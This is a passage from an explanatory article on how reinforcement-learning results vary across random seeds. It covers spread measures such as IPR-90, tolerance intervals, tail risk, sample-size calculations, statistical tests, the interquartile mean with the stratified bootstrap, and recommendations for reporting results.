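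The division makes tasks with different scales comparable. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the minimum and maximum are always 0 and 1,000. Most MuJoCo tasks have no obvious maximum, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their experiments, which were 13 and 3,749 on Hopper and −529 and 8,718 on HalfCheetah. The percentages therefore depend on which algorithms the experiment included. If the maximum for HalfCheetah were 14,824, the reference score in *ProDVI*, every percentage for that task would fall by about 40%. MuJoCo figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same bounds.

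The choice of 90% is a compromise. A range from the lowest to the highest score would depend on two extreme runs, while a much narrower range would leave out too many bad ones. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the exact figure has no theoretical basis.

Any such cutoff can miss rare outcomes. If only four of the 100 runs in the example failed, the 5th percentile would be 800 and the IPR-90 would be 0%. With anywhere from six to 94 failures, the IPR-90 would be 80%. It therefore needs to be reported with the median, which in this example is 800 when most runs succeed and 0 when most fail.

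Percentiles near the ends of a distribution also take more runs to estimate than the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 2.1 times that of the mean, so estimating it as precisely takes about 4.5 times as many runs. Small samples can also miss the failures. If 30% of runs fail, there is a 17% chance that five runs include no failure, in which case the IPR-90 is 0%. Tanaka and Mahmood say that their measure is less suitable when each run is very expensive, as with large language models, but they argue that even with five runs it is more faithful to the observed scores than a standard deviation.

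### Supervised learning, robots and Atari games

For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood used supervised learning to train 100 networks on each of three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, and finding objects in larger ones. No run failed, and the highest min-max IPR-90 was 5%, which they took as a rule of thumb for a reasonable spread.

This is a demanding standard. Part of the contrast may exist because some of the supervised tasks are easy, and networks that recognise nearly every digit can't differ much in accuracy. But the result also fits the earlier point that a fixed dataset removes the feedback that arises when an agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

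Tanaka and Mahmood trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms 100 times on each of the 48 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, and all four exceeded 5% on average. The algorithms were PPO, SAC, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead, with a value function to estimate the rewards after that. TD-MPC2 is a later version designed for a wider range of tasks.

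| Algorithm | Time steps per run | Median score | Tasks where even the 95th-percentile run scored below 200 | Min-max IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9% | 26 | 29.3% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4% | 24 | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8% | 17 | 12.0% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7% | 19 | 18.2% |

The median scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over all 48 tasks. The IPR-90 figures are averages over only 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because at least one algorithm failed on them in nearly every run, and runs that all fail have very similar scores. Including those tasks would have made the weakest algorithms look consistent.

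On the remaining tasks, TD-MPC had the smallest spread, although it trained for only a twentieth as long as PPO. On walker-stand, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900, while those of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 varied very little. TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median than TD-MPC but a wider spread, and its 5th-percentile runs scored a little lower on average.

The size of TD-MPC's lead depends on the choice of tasks. If the average for each algorithm includes every task where its own 95th-percentile run reached 200, TD-MPC's IPR-90 rises to 13.4% and SAC's falls to 18.8%. The lead also depends on the measurement period. Measured over the last 100,000 time steps instead of the whole run, the spread on the 21 shared tasks was 33.4% for PPO, 25.3% for SAC and 10.5% for TD-MPC.

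Even TD-MPC's spread is at least twice the 5% found in supervised learning. On 17 of the 48 tasks, almost all its runs scored below 200, so a user could expect a poor agent on those tasks whatever the seed.

Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. The average IPR-90 was 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. They concluded that Rainbow raises scores without solving the problem of variation. This is true on the scale of the whole game, but Rainbow's runs are much more consistent relative to their own typical score:

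| Algorithm | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11.1% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| Rainbow | 48.8% | 56.7% | 63.2% |

In these averages over the five games, a bad DQN run scores less than half as much as a typical DQN run, while a bad Rainbow run scores 86% as much as a typical Rainbow run. Rainbow's bad runs also beat DQN's good ones by a wide margin, so a researcher who trained each algorithm once would usually rank them correctly.

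### Tolerance intervals

The 5th and 95th percentiles of a sample describe only the runs in that sample, and another 100 runs would have somewhat different percentiles. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests allowing for this with a tolerance interval, a range built to contain a chosen share of all possible runs (such as 90%) with a chosen confidence (such as 95%). The experimenter constructs one by widening the range between the sample percentiles by an amount that depends on the number of runs.

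A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs are added. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a tolerance interval instead converges to the true range of the runs. The paper demonstrates a tolerance interval for 90% of runs, using 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, a simple control task.

The number of runs is the main obstacle. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the widest interval that n runs can provide goes from the lowest score to the highest. The probability that this interval contains at least a share β of all possible runs is

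1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)βⁿ

For β = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Runs | Probability that the range from lowest to highest contains at least 90% of possible runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 46 | 95% |

It takes at least 46 runs to have 95% confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest observed score covers at least 90% of the distribution of an algorithm's scores. With five runs, that range will probably miss more than a tenth of the distribution.

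Tolerance intervals can show whether a change to an algorithm improves its worst runs. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used them for agents that learn by replaying stored experience. The interval was widest with one replay per time step, much narrower with 8, and narrowest with 32. Its lower end was also higher with 8 or 32 replays than with one, so the worst runs had improved.

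### Tail risk

Chan and colleagues designed separate metrics for different aspects of reliability and found that these could reveal strengths and weaknesses that the mean or median hides. One aspect is tail risk, the risk of a very bad outcome, which may matter most to someone who will deploy a single trained agent. A common measure of tail risk, borrowed from finance, is the conditional value at risk, which is the average score of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%.

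In the 70/30 example, the worst five of the 100 runs all failed, so their average is 0. The differences between the measures are clearer when failures are rarer. The table compares the original example with a version in which only four runs fail:

| Measure | 30 of 100 runs fail | 4 of 100 runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 560 | 768 |
| Standard error of the mean | 37 | 16 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 193 to 927 | 611 to 925 |
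| Median | 800 | 800 |
| Min-max IPR-90 | 80% | 0% |
| Tolerance interval (90% of runs, 95% confidence) | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | 160 |

With four failures, the IPR-90 is 0%, which makes the algorithm look perfectly reliable. The tolerance interval still extends down to 0, because with 100 runs it can leave out at most three. This is sensible, since an algorithm that fails 6% of the time could easily produce only four failures in 100 runs. But the interval is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show how common failures are. The average of the worst 5% is 160 because it includes the four failures and one run that scored 800. It changes gradually with the number of failures instead of jumping from one extreme to the other.

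Estimating this average also takes many runs. The worst 5% of 100 runs is only five scores, and ten runs have a 60% chance of including none from the worst 5% of the distribution. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 runs.

### Performance profiles

A graph can show the whole distribution without choosing a cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that scored higher than each score τ. In the 70/30 example, the line starts at 0.7, stays flat until 800 and then drops to 0. The flat stretch shows that no run scored between 0 and 800, and its height shows that 30% of the runs failed. When scores can't be negative, the area under the line equals the mean, which here is 0.7 × 800 = 560.

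Agarwal and colleagues designed these profiles for comparing algorithms over many tasks at once. After rescaling the scores so that tasks are comparable, they pool them. With M tasks and N runs per task, the height of the line at τ is

(number of scores above τ) / (M × N)

A single extreme run can move the line by at most 1/(M × N). Pooling also reduces the number of runs needed per task. Agarwal and colleagues drew profiles for 26 Atari games from ten runs per game, or 260 scores per algorithm, with bootstrapped 95% confidence bands. Ten runs of one game would have given a much rougher profile. They advise against an older kind of profile that plots only the mean score for each task, because it would reduce the 70/30 example to a single score of 560 and hide the failures.

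However, a profile pooled across tasks doesn't separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. Suppose one algorithm fails in 30% of its runs on each of ten tasks, and another always succeeds on seven of the tasks and always fails on the other three. If every success scores 800 and every failure 0, the two pooled profiles are identical, even though the first algorithm has a large run-to-run variance and the second has none.

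Separate profiles for each task would show the difference. Tanaka and Mahmood object that this takes too many plots, since their own experiment with two algorithms on 59 tasks would have needed 118. They prefer the IPR-90 because it reduces each plot to one number. For a study of one or two tasks, though, a profile takes little space and shows a 4% failure rate that the IPR-90 would miss.

### Separating runs from episodes

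All of these measures take each run's score as exact, although it usually includes some luck in the test episodes. If the episodes are independent, the two sources of variation add up as follows:

variance of run scores = variance between runs + (variance within a policy) / (episodes per run)

The variance within a policy is how much the return varies from one episode to the next while the policy stays fixed. Averaging over n episodes divides this variance by n but does not change the variance between runs.

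Suppose the scores of several runs have a standard deviation of 120, each score is an average of ten episodes, and a single policy's returns have a standard deviation of 100 from episode to episode. The variance of the run scores is 120² = 14,400, of which variation between episodes accounts for 100² / 10 = 1,000. The remaining 13,400 is the variance between runs, which gives a standard deviation of about 116. More test episodes would therefore hardly narrow the spread. But with only one episode per run, the standard deviation of the scores would be √(13,400 + 10,000), or about 153.

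If the run scores instead have a standard deviation of only 35, their variance is 1,225, and luck in the episodes still accounts for 1,000 of it. The remaining variance of 225 gives a standard deviation between policies of √225 = 15, so most of the apparent variation between policies is due to testing.

The calculation requires the return of every test episode, which many papers don't publish. Because it subtracts one estimate from another, the estimated variance between runs can come out negative when there are few runs, which means that it is indistinguishable from zero in the data. The variance left after the subtraction also still includes variation between checkpoints.

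Luck in individual episodes hardly affects the scores of Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO runs. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite last at most 1,000 steps, so each score is an average over at least 10,000 episodes. Luck can matter a great deal when researchers test on a handful of games.

Clary and colleagues measured how much a trained policy's scores vary between episodes on five Atari games. They trained A2C, ACKTR and PPO with ten seeds each per game, using the default settings of a public codebase, and ran each of the 150 agents for 100 episodes. For some pairs of algorithm and game, all ten agents had similar score distributions. A researcher who tested these agents on only a few episodes each would have seen different averages and might have attributed the differences to the seeds.

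On Breakout, one group of ten agents averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2, but the individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the game's first level. If the standard error is based on all 1,000 games, the scores had a standard deviation of about 100 points. An average over ten games would then have a standard error of about 32, enough to make two equally good agents look quite different.

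Two peaks can also come from either source. On Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents had two peaks, so the same agent sometimes had a good game and sometimes a bad one. Their mean of about 2,425 points was one of the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all the agents. Training a new agent may help on Space Invaders, because some agents are better than others, but a new agent on Q\*bert could have the same two peaks.

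This variation affects anyone who trains several agents and keeps the best. Choosing the agent with the highest single score favours erratic agents, whose scores are more extreme in both directions. Choosing by average score is safer, but the winner's average will still tend to overstate its true performance, as happens with hyperparameters tuned on lucky seeds. As one remedy, Clary and colleagues suggest testing the chosen agent again on new games, which takes far less computation than training another agent.

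### A calmer case

Differences between seeds are sometimes small. *Beyond Success Rates* reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 3 to 8 percentage points of success rate for agents trained on fixed datasets, and describes this spread as small. The experiment covered two maze tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with 64 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and five seeds per setting.

The figures are low partly because the agents, as in supervised learning, gathered no data of their own, and partly because the runs shared much of their training. The experiment had four phases, and in each phase after the first, every run started from the same trained network. Within those phases, the five seeds for a setting differed only in which data and goals the program drew for its updates. Five agents trained separately from random starting weights might have varied more.

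On the other hand, part of the measured variance probably comes from testing. The paper describes ten test episodes per run. If each episode were an independent coin flip with a 50% chance of success, luck alone would produce a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, over four times the highest reported variance of about 0.006. So either the tests were less random than that, perhaps because some goals were easy for an agent and others out of its reach, or the scores came from more episodes. Any remaining luck would mean that the trained policies differed even less than the published variances suggest.

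Whether a standard deviation of 3 to 8 percentage points is small depends on the comparison. In one of the robot-arm tasks, the mean success rate over all settings was 70% for the best algorithm and 7% for the worst, a gap too large to plausibly be due to seeds. In the smaller maze, the two best algorithms averaged 67% and 66%, so a single run of each would be almost no help in telling which was better. The spread is not small by Tanaka and Mahmood's rule of thumb. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so these figures would correspond to a min-max IPR-90 of roughly 11% to 25%, about the same as for TD-MPC and SAC.

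## How many runs a comparison needs, and what to report

Researchers can compare two algorithms fairly even when results vary widely between runs, because the standard error of an average shrinks as they add runs. The number of runs they need depends on how large the spread between runs is relative to the difference they want to detect.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose a researcher trains each of two algorithms n times, and the scores of both have a standard deviation of σ. Each average has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of

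SE = σ · √(2/n)

At the 5% level, a measured difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short of the threshold half of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real difference in 80% of experiments. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

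Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per algorithm:

n = 2 · 2.80² · (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

If the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, the rule gives:

| True difference, as a share of the mean | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 565 |
| 10% | 141 |
| 20% | 35 |
| 30% | 16 |
| 50% | 6 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The smallest run counts are slightly too low, because a researcher with only a few runs also has to estimate σ from them.

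Engstrom and colleagues found that nine additions to PPO's code raised its score on Hopper by 371 points, with standard deviations of about 550 and 620 for the two versions. By the rule, detecting a difference of that size takes 39 runs per version, and they had at least 80. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, uses the same calculation. With the spread measured there, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per configuration, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred.

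In all these formulas, n is the number of training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that one trained model tested on 200 questions still counts as one run.

Comparing success rates takes more runs than these figures might suggest. If a run succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) is p(1 − p). To tell a success rate of 70% from one of 80%, a researcher needs

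2.80² · (0.7 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

runs of each algorithm. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of network on a navigation benchmark and gives lower numbers: 93 seeds to detect a 10-point gap in the share of runs that learn the task, and 369 for a 5-point gap. These figures imply that the two networks had the same outcome on almost nine seeds in ten, which leaves less variation to average out.

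That comparison was paired, meaning both networks trained with the same seeds and the test used the difference within each pair. Pairing helps only if a seed that is lucky for one algorithm tends to be lucky for the other. Agarwal and colleagues trained one Atari algorithm 100 times, then repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was small because their GPU calculations were not deterministic. If the seed is such a weak predictor of how a second run of the same algorithm does, it will hardly predict how a different algorithm does.

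### Estimating the spread first

The rule requires σ, which researchers do not know before training. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend a pilot study. In their example, they compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. In a pilot with five runs each, the action-noise version averaged 3,523 (standard deviation 1,341) and the weight-noise version averaged 4,905 (standard deviation 990). The difference of 1,382 points was not significant (p = 0.1).

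Their power calculation showed that five runs would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. They therefore trained ten agents with each version. The averages were now 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant. (Their calculation used a one-sided threshold, which is easier to pass. The two-sided rule above gives about 12 runs.)

One risk of planning this way is that the measured difference is uncertain. In the pilot it had a standard error of about 745 points, so the true difference could have been half as large, which would require four times as many runs. It is better to enter the smallest improvement that would matter in practice, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises.

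The standard deviation is uncertain too, and its error gets squared. For normally distributed scores, these are the 95% ranges for the number of runs that a researcher really needs, relative to the calculated number:

| Runs in the pilot | Runs really needed, relative to the calculation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 times |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 and advise using more runs than the calculation prescribes. In one of their examples, a researcher plans seven runs after an unlucky pilot of five, but the comparison needs 17. Twenty pilot runs are more than most papers use for their final results, but the researcher can include them in the final comparison if they fix the total number of runs before testing for a difference.

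### Choosing a test

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal standard deviations. They also tried the bootstrap, counting the difference as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

Welch's test and the bootstrap can both indicate a difference between two sets of runs of the same algorithm. In one example, two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah came from the same DDPG program, as in the seed-split experiment of Henderson and colleagues. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

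Colas and colleagues measured false positives by taking 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drawing two groups from them at random. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a significant difference in about 10% of the draws, twice the intended rate. The rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) extended this to six tests, using scores drawn from a normal distribution, a skewed one and one with two peaks, and from 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. The bootstrap again produced too many false positives, and the paper advises against using it for a single task with fewer than 50 runs.

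In these simulations, the Mann-Whitney test did badly whenever the two algorithms' scores had distributions of different shapes. Textbooks often recommend it for scores that are not normally distributed, because it uses only their ranks. But it can detect a difference in shape as well as in median, and more data make it more sensitive to both. When one distribution was skewed and the other was symmetric with the same median, the false positive rate therefore rose with the number of runs. This matters in reinforcement learning, where one algorithm may have a group of failed runs and the other none.

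Welch's test was among the most robust, but its false-positive rate could still reach about 10% when one distribution was skewed. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%. This raises the factor in the sample-size rule from 15.7 to 23.4, so a comparison needs about 50% more runs.

Their simulations agree with the rule. For normally distributed scores, Welch's test had the following power:

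| True difference | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each | 50 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 standard deviation | 27% | 55% | 86% | – | – |
| 2 standard deviations | 77% | 99% | – | – | – |

Five runs are therefore adequate only for differences of about two standard deviations. In the real runs, SAC's mean was 0.93 standard deviations above TD3's, and Colas and colleagues report that 10 to 15 runs are enough to detect this. But the rule gives 18, and in their own table ten runs have only 55% power for a slightly larger difference, so 20 is safer.

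### A hundred runs on 26 Atari games

On a benchmark with many games, researchers also have to combine the scores into one number. For Atari, they often rescaled the scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was human performance, averaged the runs for each game, and took the median of those averages.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how stable the median score is on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The team trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. They then drew a few runs at random from each set of 100, allowing repeats, and calculated the median score. They did this 100,000 times for each sample size. The resulting medians are the scores that different research groups might have published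 for the same algorithm.

The medians varied enough to put the published ranking of the algorithms in doubt. For instance, OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the hundred runs suggest that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers in the field had often assumed would be enough.

They also compared SPR with a hypothetical version whose scores were all higher by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. When they compared SPR with itself, differences of up to 20% were possible even with 100 runs on each side. The median is so unstable because it depends directly on only two of the 26 games, the 13th and 14th in order of score, while the other 24 affect it only through their rank.

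The median is also biased, so its average over many small experiments differs from the true value. In an invented example with three games, an agent always scores 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. On the third it scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a true mean of 0.5. The median of the three true means is 0.3. With one run per game, however, the median is 0.1 when the third score is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1, so it averages 0.2, which is a third too low.

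The median's bias shrinks with more runs, so two papers that use different numbers of runs may report different medians for the same algorithm. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its improvement over DrQ. The direction and size of the bias varied between algorithms.

The evaluation protocol mattered even more. The published CURL score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while the DER score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its score was far above CURL's published result. Their experiments strongly favour DER, although CURL had appeared to be better from the published scores.

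They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, they calculated the probability that a run of the newer algorithm beats a run of the older one. For many of the claimed improvements it was only 50% to 70%, and in one case 40% to 50%. An improvement can still be well established when this probability is, say, 64%. If the scores are normally distributed and the newer algorithm's mean is half a standard deviation higher, one of its runs will win 64% of the time, however precisely the two means are measured.

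### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM). Take two games with four runs each, already rescaled:

- Game A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4
- Game B: 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0

The IQM pools all eight scores and sorts them, drops the lowest two (0.1 and 0.2) and the highest two (1.0 and 6.0), and averages the rest:

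(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.525

The ordinary mean is 1.175, and more than half of it comes from the single score of 6.0. Some Atari agents score over 50 times the human level on one game, and a score that high can dominate the mean. The IQM leaves out such extremes but still averages the middle half of the scores, so it is much more stable than the median.

To show how uncertain the IQM is, Agarwal and colleagues use the stratified bootstrap. "Stratified" means that the program resamples each game separately:

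1. Draw four scores at random from game A's four, allowing repeats, and four from game B's in the same way.
2. Calculate the IQM of the eight drawn scores.
3. Repeat many times (they use 50,000).
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested its bootstrap confidence intervals on 200 runs of Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), by drawing small sets of runs and counting how often the interval contained the interquartile mean (IQM) of all 200. The intervals contained it about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

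With three runs on one task, a bootstrap that resamples the scores with replacement draws the lowest score all three times in 1/27 of resamples, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% percentile interval is the lowest score, and by the same argument the upper end is the highest. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

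Pooling many games helps because errors in different games partly cancel, but resampling only three scores per game still understates the variance by a third on average. A 95% bootstrap interval for the mean over many games is then about 18% too narrow and covers the true value about 89% of the time. For the mean score on a single game, Agarwal and colleagues found that the bootstrap needs at least 20 to 30 runs, and that even 30 were too few on many games.

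Unlike Colas and colleagues, they would rather avoid significance tests. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's lead over DER was not significant, and a reader might have concluded that the two were equally good. With more runs, the lead became significant. An interval for the difference is less likely to mislead, because it also shows how large a difference the data still allow. Reporting an interval changes how results are presented more than how many runs are needed. An experiment with 80% power to detect a certain difference has a 95% interval that extends about 70% of that difference in each direction.

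### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The IQM limits the influence of extreme scores, but this also means it can understate failures. In the earlier example, where 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560 but the IQM is 720. An algorithm that scored 700 in every run would have a slightly lower IQM but a much higher mean. If only 25 of the 100 runs failed, the IQM would be 800, the same as if none had failed.

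When scores are pooled across games, the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards, may also come mostly from the hardest games. If an algorithm scores zero on six of 26 games, improving it on only those games might leave the IQM unchanged.

The confidence interval of the interquartile mean (IQM) does not show the failed runs either. Tanaka and Mahmood object that researchers often report this interval as if it described variation between runs.

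The IQM suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new method improves typical performance across a benchmark, especially when a few games have very high scores. It can also suit a team that trains several agents and discards the failures, if failed runs use few resources and are easy to recognise. The failure rate matters more to someone who will train one agent and depend on it. The mean is the right summary when every run counts equally, for example when many users each train their own agent.

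Agarwal and colleagues also propose a measure that does reflect failures, the optimality gap. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, with runs above the target counted as zero. With a target of 800, the gap in the 70/30 example is 0.3 × 800 = 240. The algorithm that always scores 700 has a gap of 100, so it ranks first by this measure.

### The best of several runs

Reporting the best run instead of the average produces a bias that anyone can calculate. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score depends on the number of runs as follows:

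| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Overstatement if the standard deviation is 30% of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 46% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 56% |

If a new algorithm and an old one are equally good, a researcher who compares the best of five runs of the new one with the average of the old one will typically find a 35% improvement.

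Choosing the best hyperparameter setting for each game also takes a maximum over runs, though less visibly. SUNRISE, another algorithm for Atari 100k, had eight settings with three runs each, and its published score used the best setting for each game. Even if all eight settings were equally good, the best of eight three-run averages would lie about 0.82 single-run standard deviations above the true mean. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure by giving DER a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect. DER's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's published advantage over it. Tuning and testing on separate seeds removes this bias.

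Agarwal and colleagues argue that reporting the best of five runs evaluates a different algorithm, "train five times and keep the best". They are answering the defence that a user can train several agents and keep the best one. They also count each set of five runs as a single run of this algorithm, so ten runs of it take 50 training runs. The comparison is also fair only if the older algorithm gets five attempts too.

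### Adding runs until the answer is clear

Testing repeatedly as runs are added increases the chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher trains five agents with each algorithm, tests the difference, and trains another batch only if it isn't significant. This can save runs compared with fixing the number in advance when one algorithm is much better. But with five tests at the 5% level, one after each batch, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

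*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) offers a statistical test that uses the results so far to decide when to stop adding runs. It was a response to the persistent habit of using few runs. Of 18 papers with MuJoCo tasks at a major machine-learning conference in 2022, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

AdaStop relies on permutation tests. Suppose each of two algorithms has five scores. If the algorithms are equivalent, the labels on the ten scores are arbitrary, and there are 252 ways to assign five scores to each algorithm. The program calculates the difference in means for each assignment and checks whether the observed difference is among the most extreme. If it is not, the researcher trains another batch of agents and repeats the test on all the scores so far. AdaStop divides the permitted 5% error rate across the planned batches.

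With six batches of five runs per algorithm, the first test may use a significance level of 5% / 6, or 0.83%. The most extreme division of the ten scores and its mirror image make up 2 of the 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five, or 0.79%. The first test can therefore distinguish two algorithms only if every run of one beat every run of the other.

When Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on HalfCheetah, allowing up to 30 runs of each, five runs of each were enough to show that SAC performed better. On Hopper, it took ten runs to distinguish SAC from DDPG and from TRPO. SAC and PPO were still not significantly different there after 30 runs, and Mathieu and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with 30 runs per algorithm would miss a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations at least a fifth of the time.

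For small samples, the test's guarantee covers the claim that two score distributions are identical, not that their means are equal, so it can flag two algorithms as different when they have the same mean but different spreads. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum at 30 or more runs per algorithm, though the test may stop much earlier.

AdaStop also handles comparisons among several algorithms. Five algorithms form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests, this raises the factor in the sample-size rule from 15.7 to about 27. AdaStop uses a method that needs fewer runs because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons.

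### What the runs cost

Training one algorithm five times on each of 50 or more Atari games, at the standard training length, takes over 1,000 days on a single GPU. Training it 141 times on each game, the number of runs in the table above, would take about 77 years.

Fewer runs per game can be enough if the result is an average over many games. Suppose scores on each of 26 games vary independently with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and every game has equal weight. The standard deviation of the overall average is then 30% / √26, or 5.9%, and detecting a 10% improvement in that average takes about six runs per game. Detecting a 10% improvement on any one game would still take 141 runs.

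Faster simulators change the calculation more. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which agents must collect reward while keeping a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. Simulation and learning both run on a GPU. On one task, training PPO for 500 million steps takes 13 minutes, so 141 runs of each of two similar algorithms would take about two and a half days.

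This speed let Tomilin and colleagues train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measure what each extra seed adds. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean and averaged it over tasks and algorithms:

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The standard error alone would fall much more slowly, from 90% at two seeds to 73% at three and 57% at five. So most of the early gain probably comes from a better estimate of the standard deviation, which two runs estimate very poorly.

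Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results. But if two algorithms each had a half-width of 22%, the half-width for the difference between them would be about 31%, far too wide to confirm a 10% improvement. With ten seeds, the half-width was only about 5% on the two easiest tasks but still around 30% on three others.

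On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval alone.

### What to report

The failures described above suggest what a paper should tell its readers:

- **The number of training runs and the reason for it.** In the DDPG example, five runs had an even chance of missing the difference. A pilot estimate of the spread and the smallest difference of interest let readers judge whether a negative result means anything.
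- **The score of every run.** An IQM of 720 can conceal that 30% of runs failed. With fewer than ten runs, Colas and colleagues recommend plotting every learning curve.
- **The failure rate, with an interval.** *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an example. When all 50 runs succeeded, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run succeeds was 92.9% to 100%. For five successes in five runs, the same formula gives 57% to 100%.
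- **An interval for the difference between the algorithms.** With three to five runs on one task, it should come from Welch's test, because bootstrap intervals are too narrow.
- **A measure of spread, labelled as such.** The interval around an average shrinks with more runs, but the risk to someone who trains one agent does not.
- **How each score arose.** The best of ten checkpoints put CURL ahead of DER. Every algorithm needs the same protocol, and any maximum over runs, checkpoints or settings needs to be stated.
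- **The number of comparisons and the rule for stopping.** Ten comparisons, or five looks at the same one, produce false positives far more often than the 5% level suggests.

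## Why some runs fail, and ways to narrow the spread

If the standard deviation between runs is halved, a comparison needs only a quarter as many runs. A single trained agent also becomes more predictable, which averaging over more runs can't achieve. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of failed runs in one algorithm and then tried to remove it.

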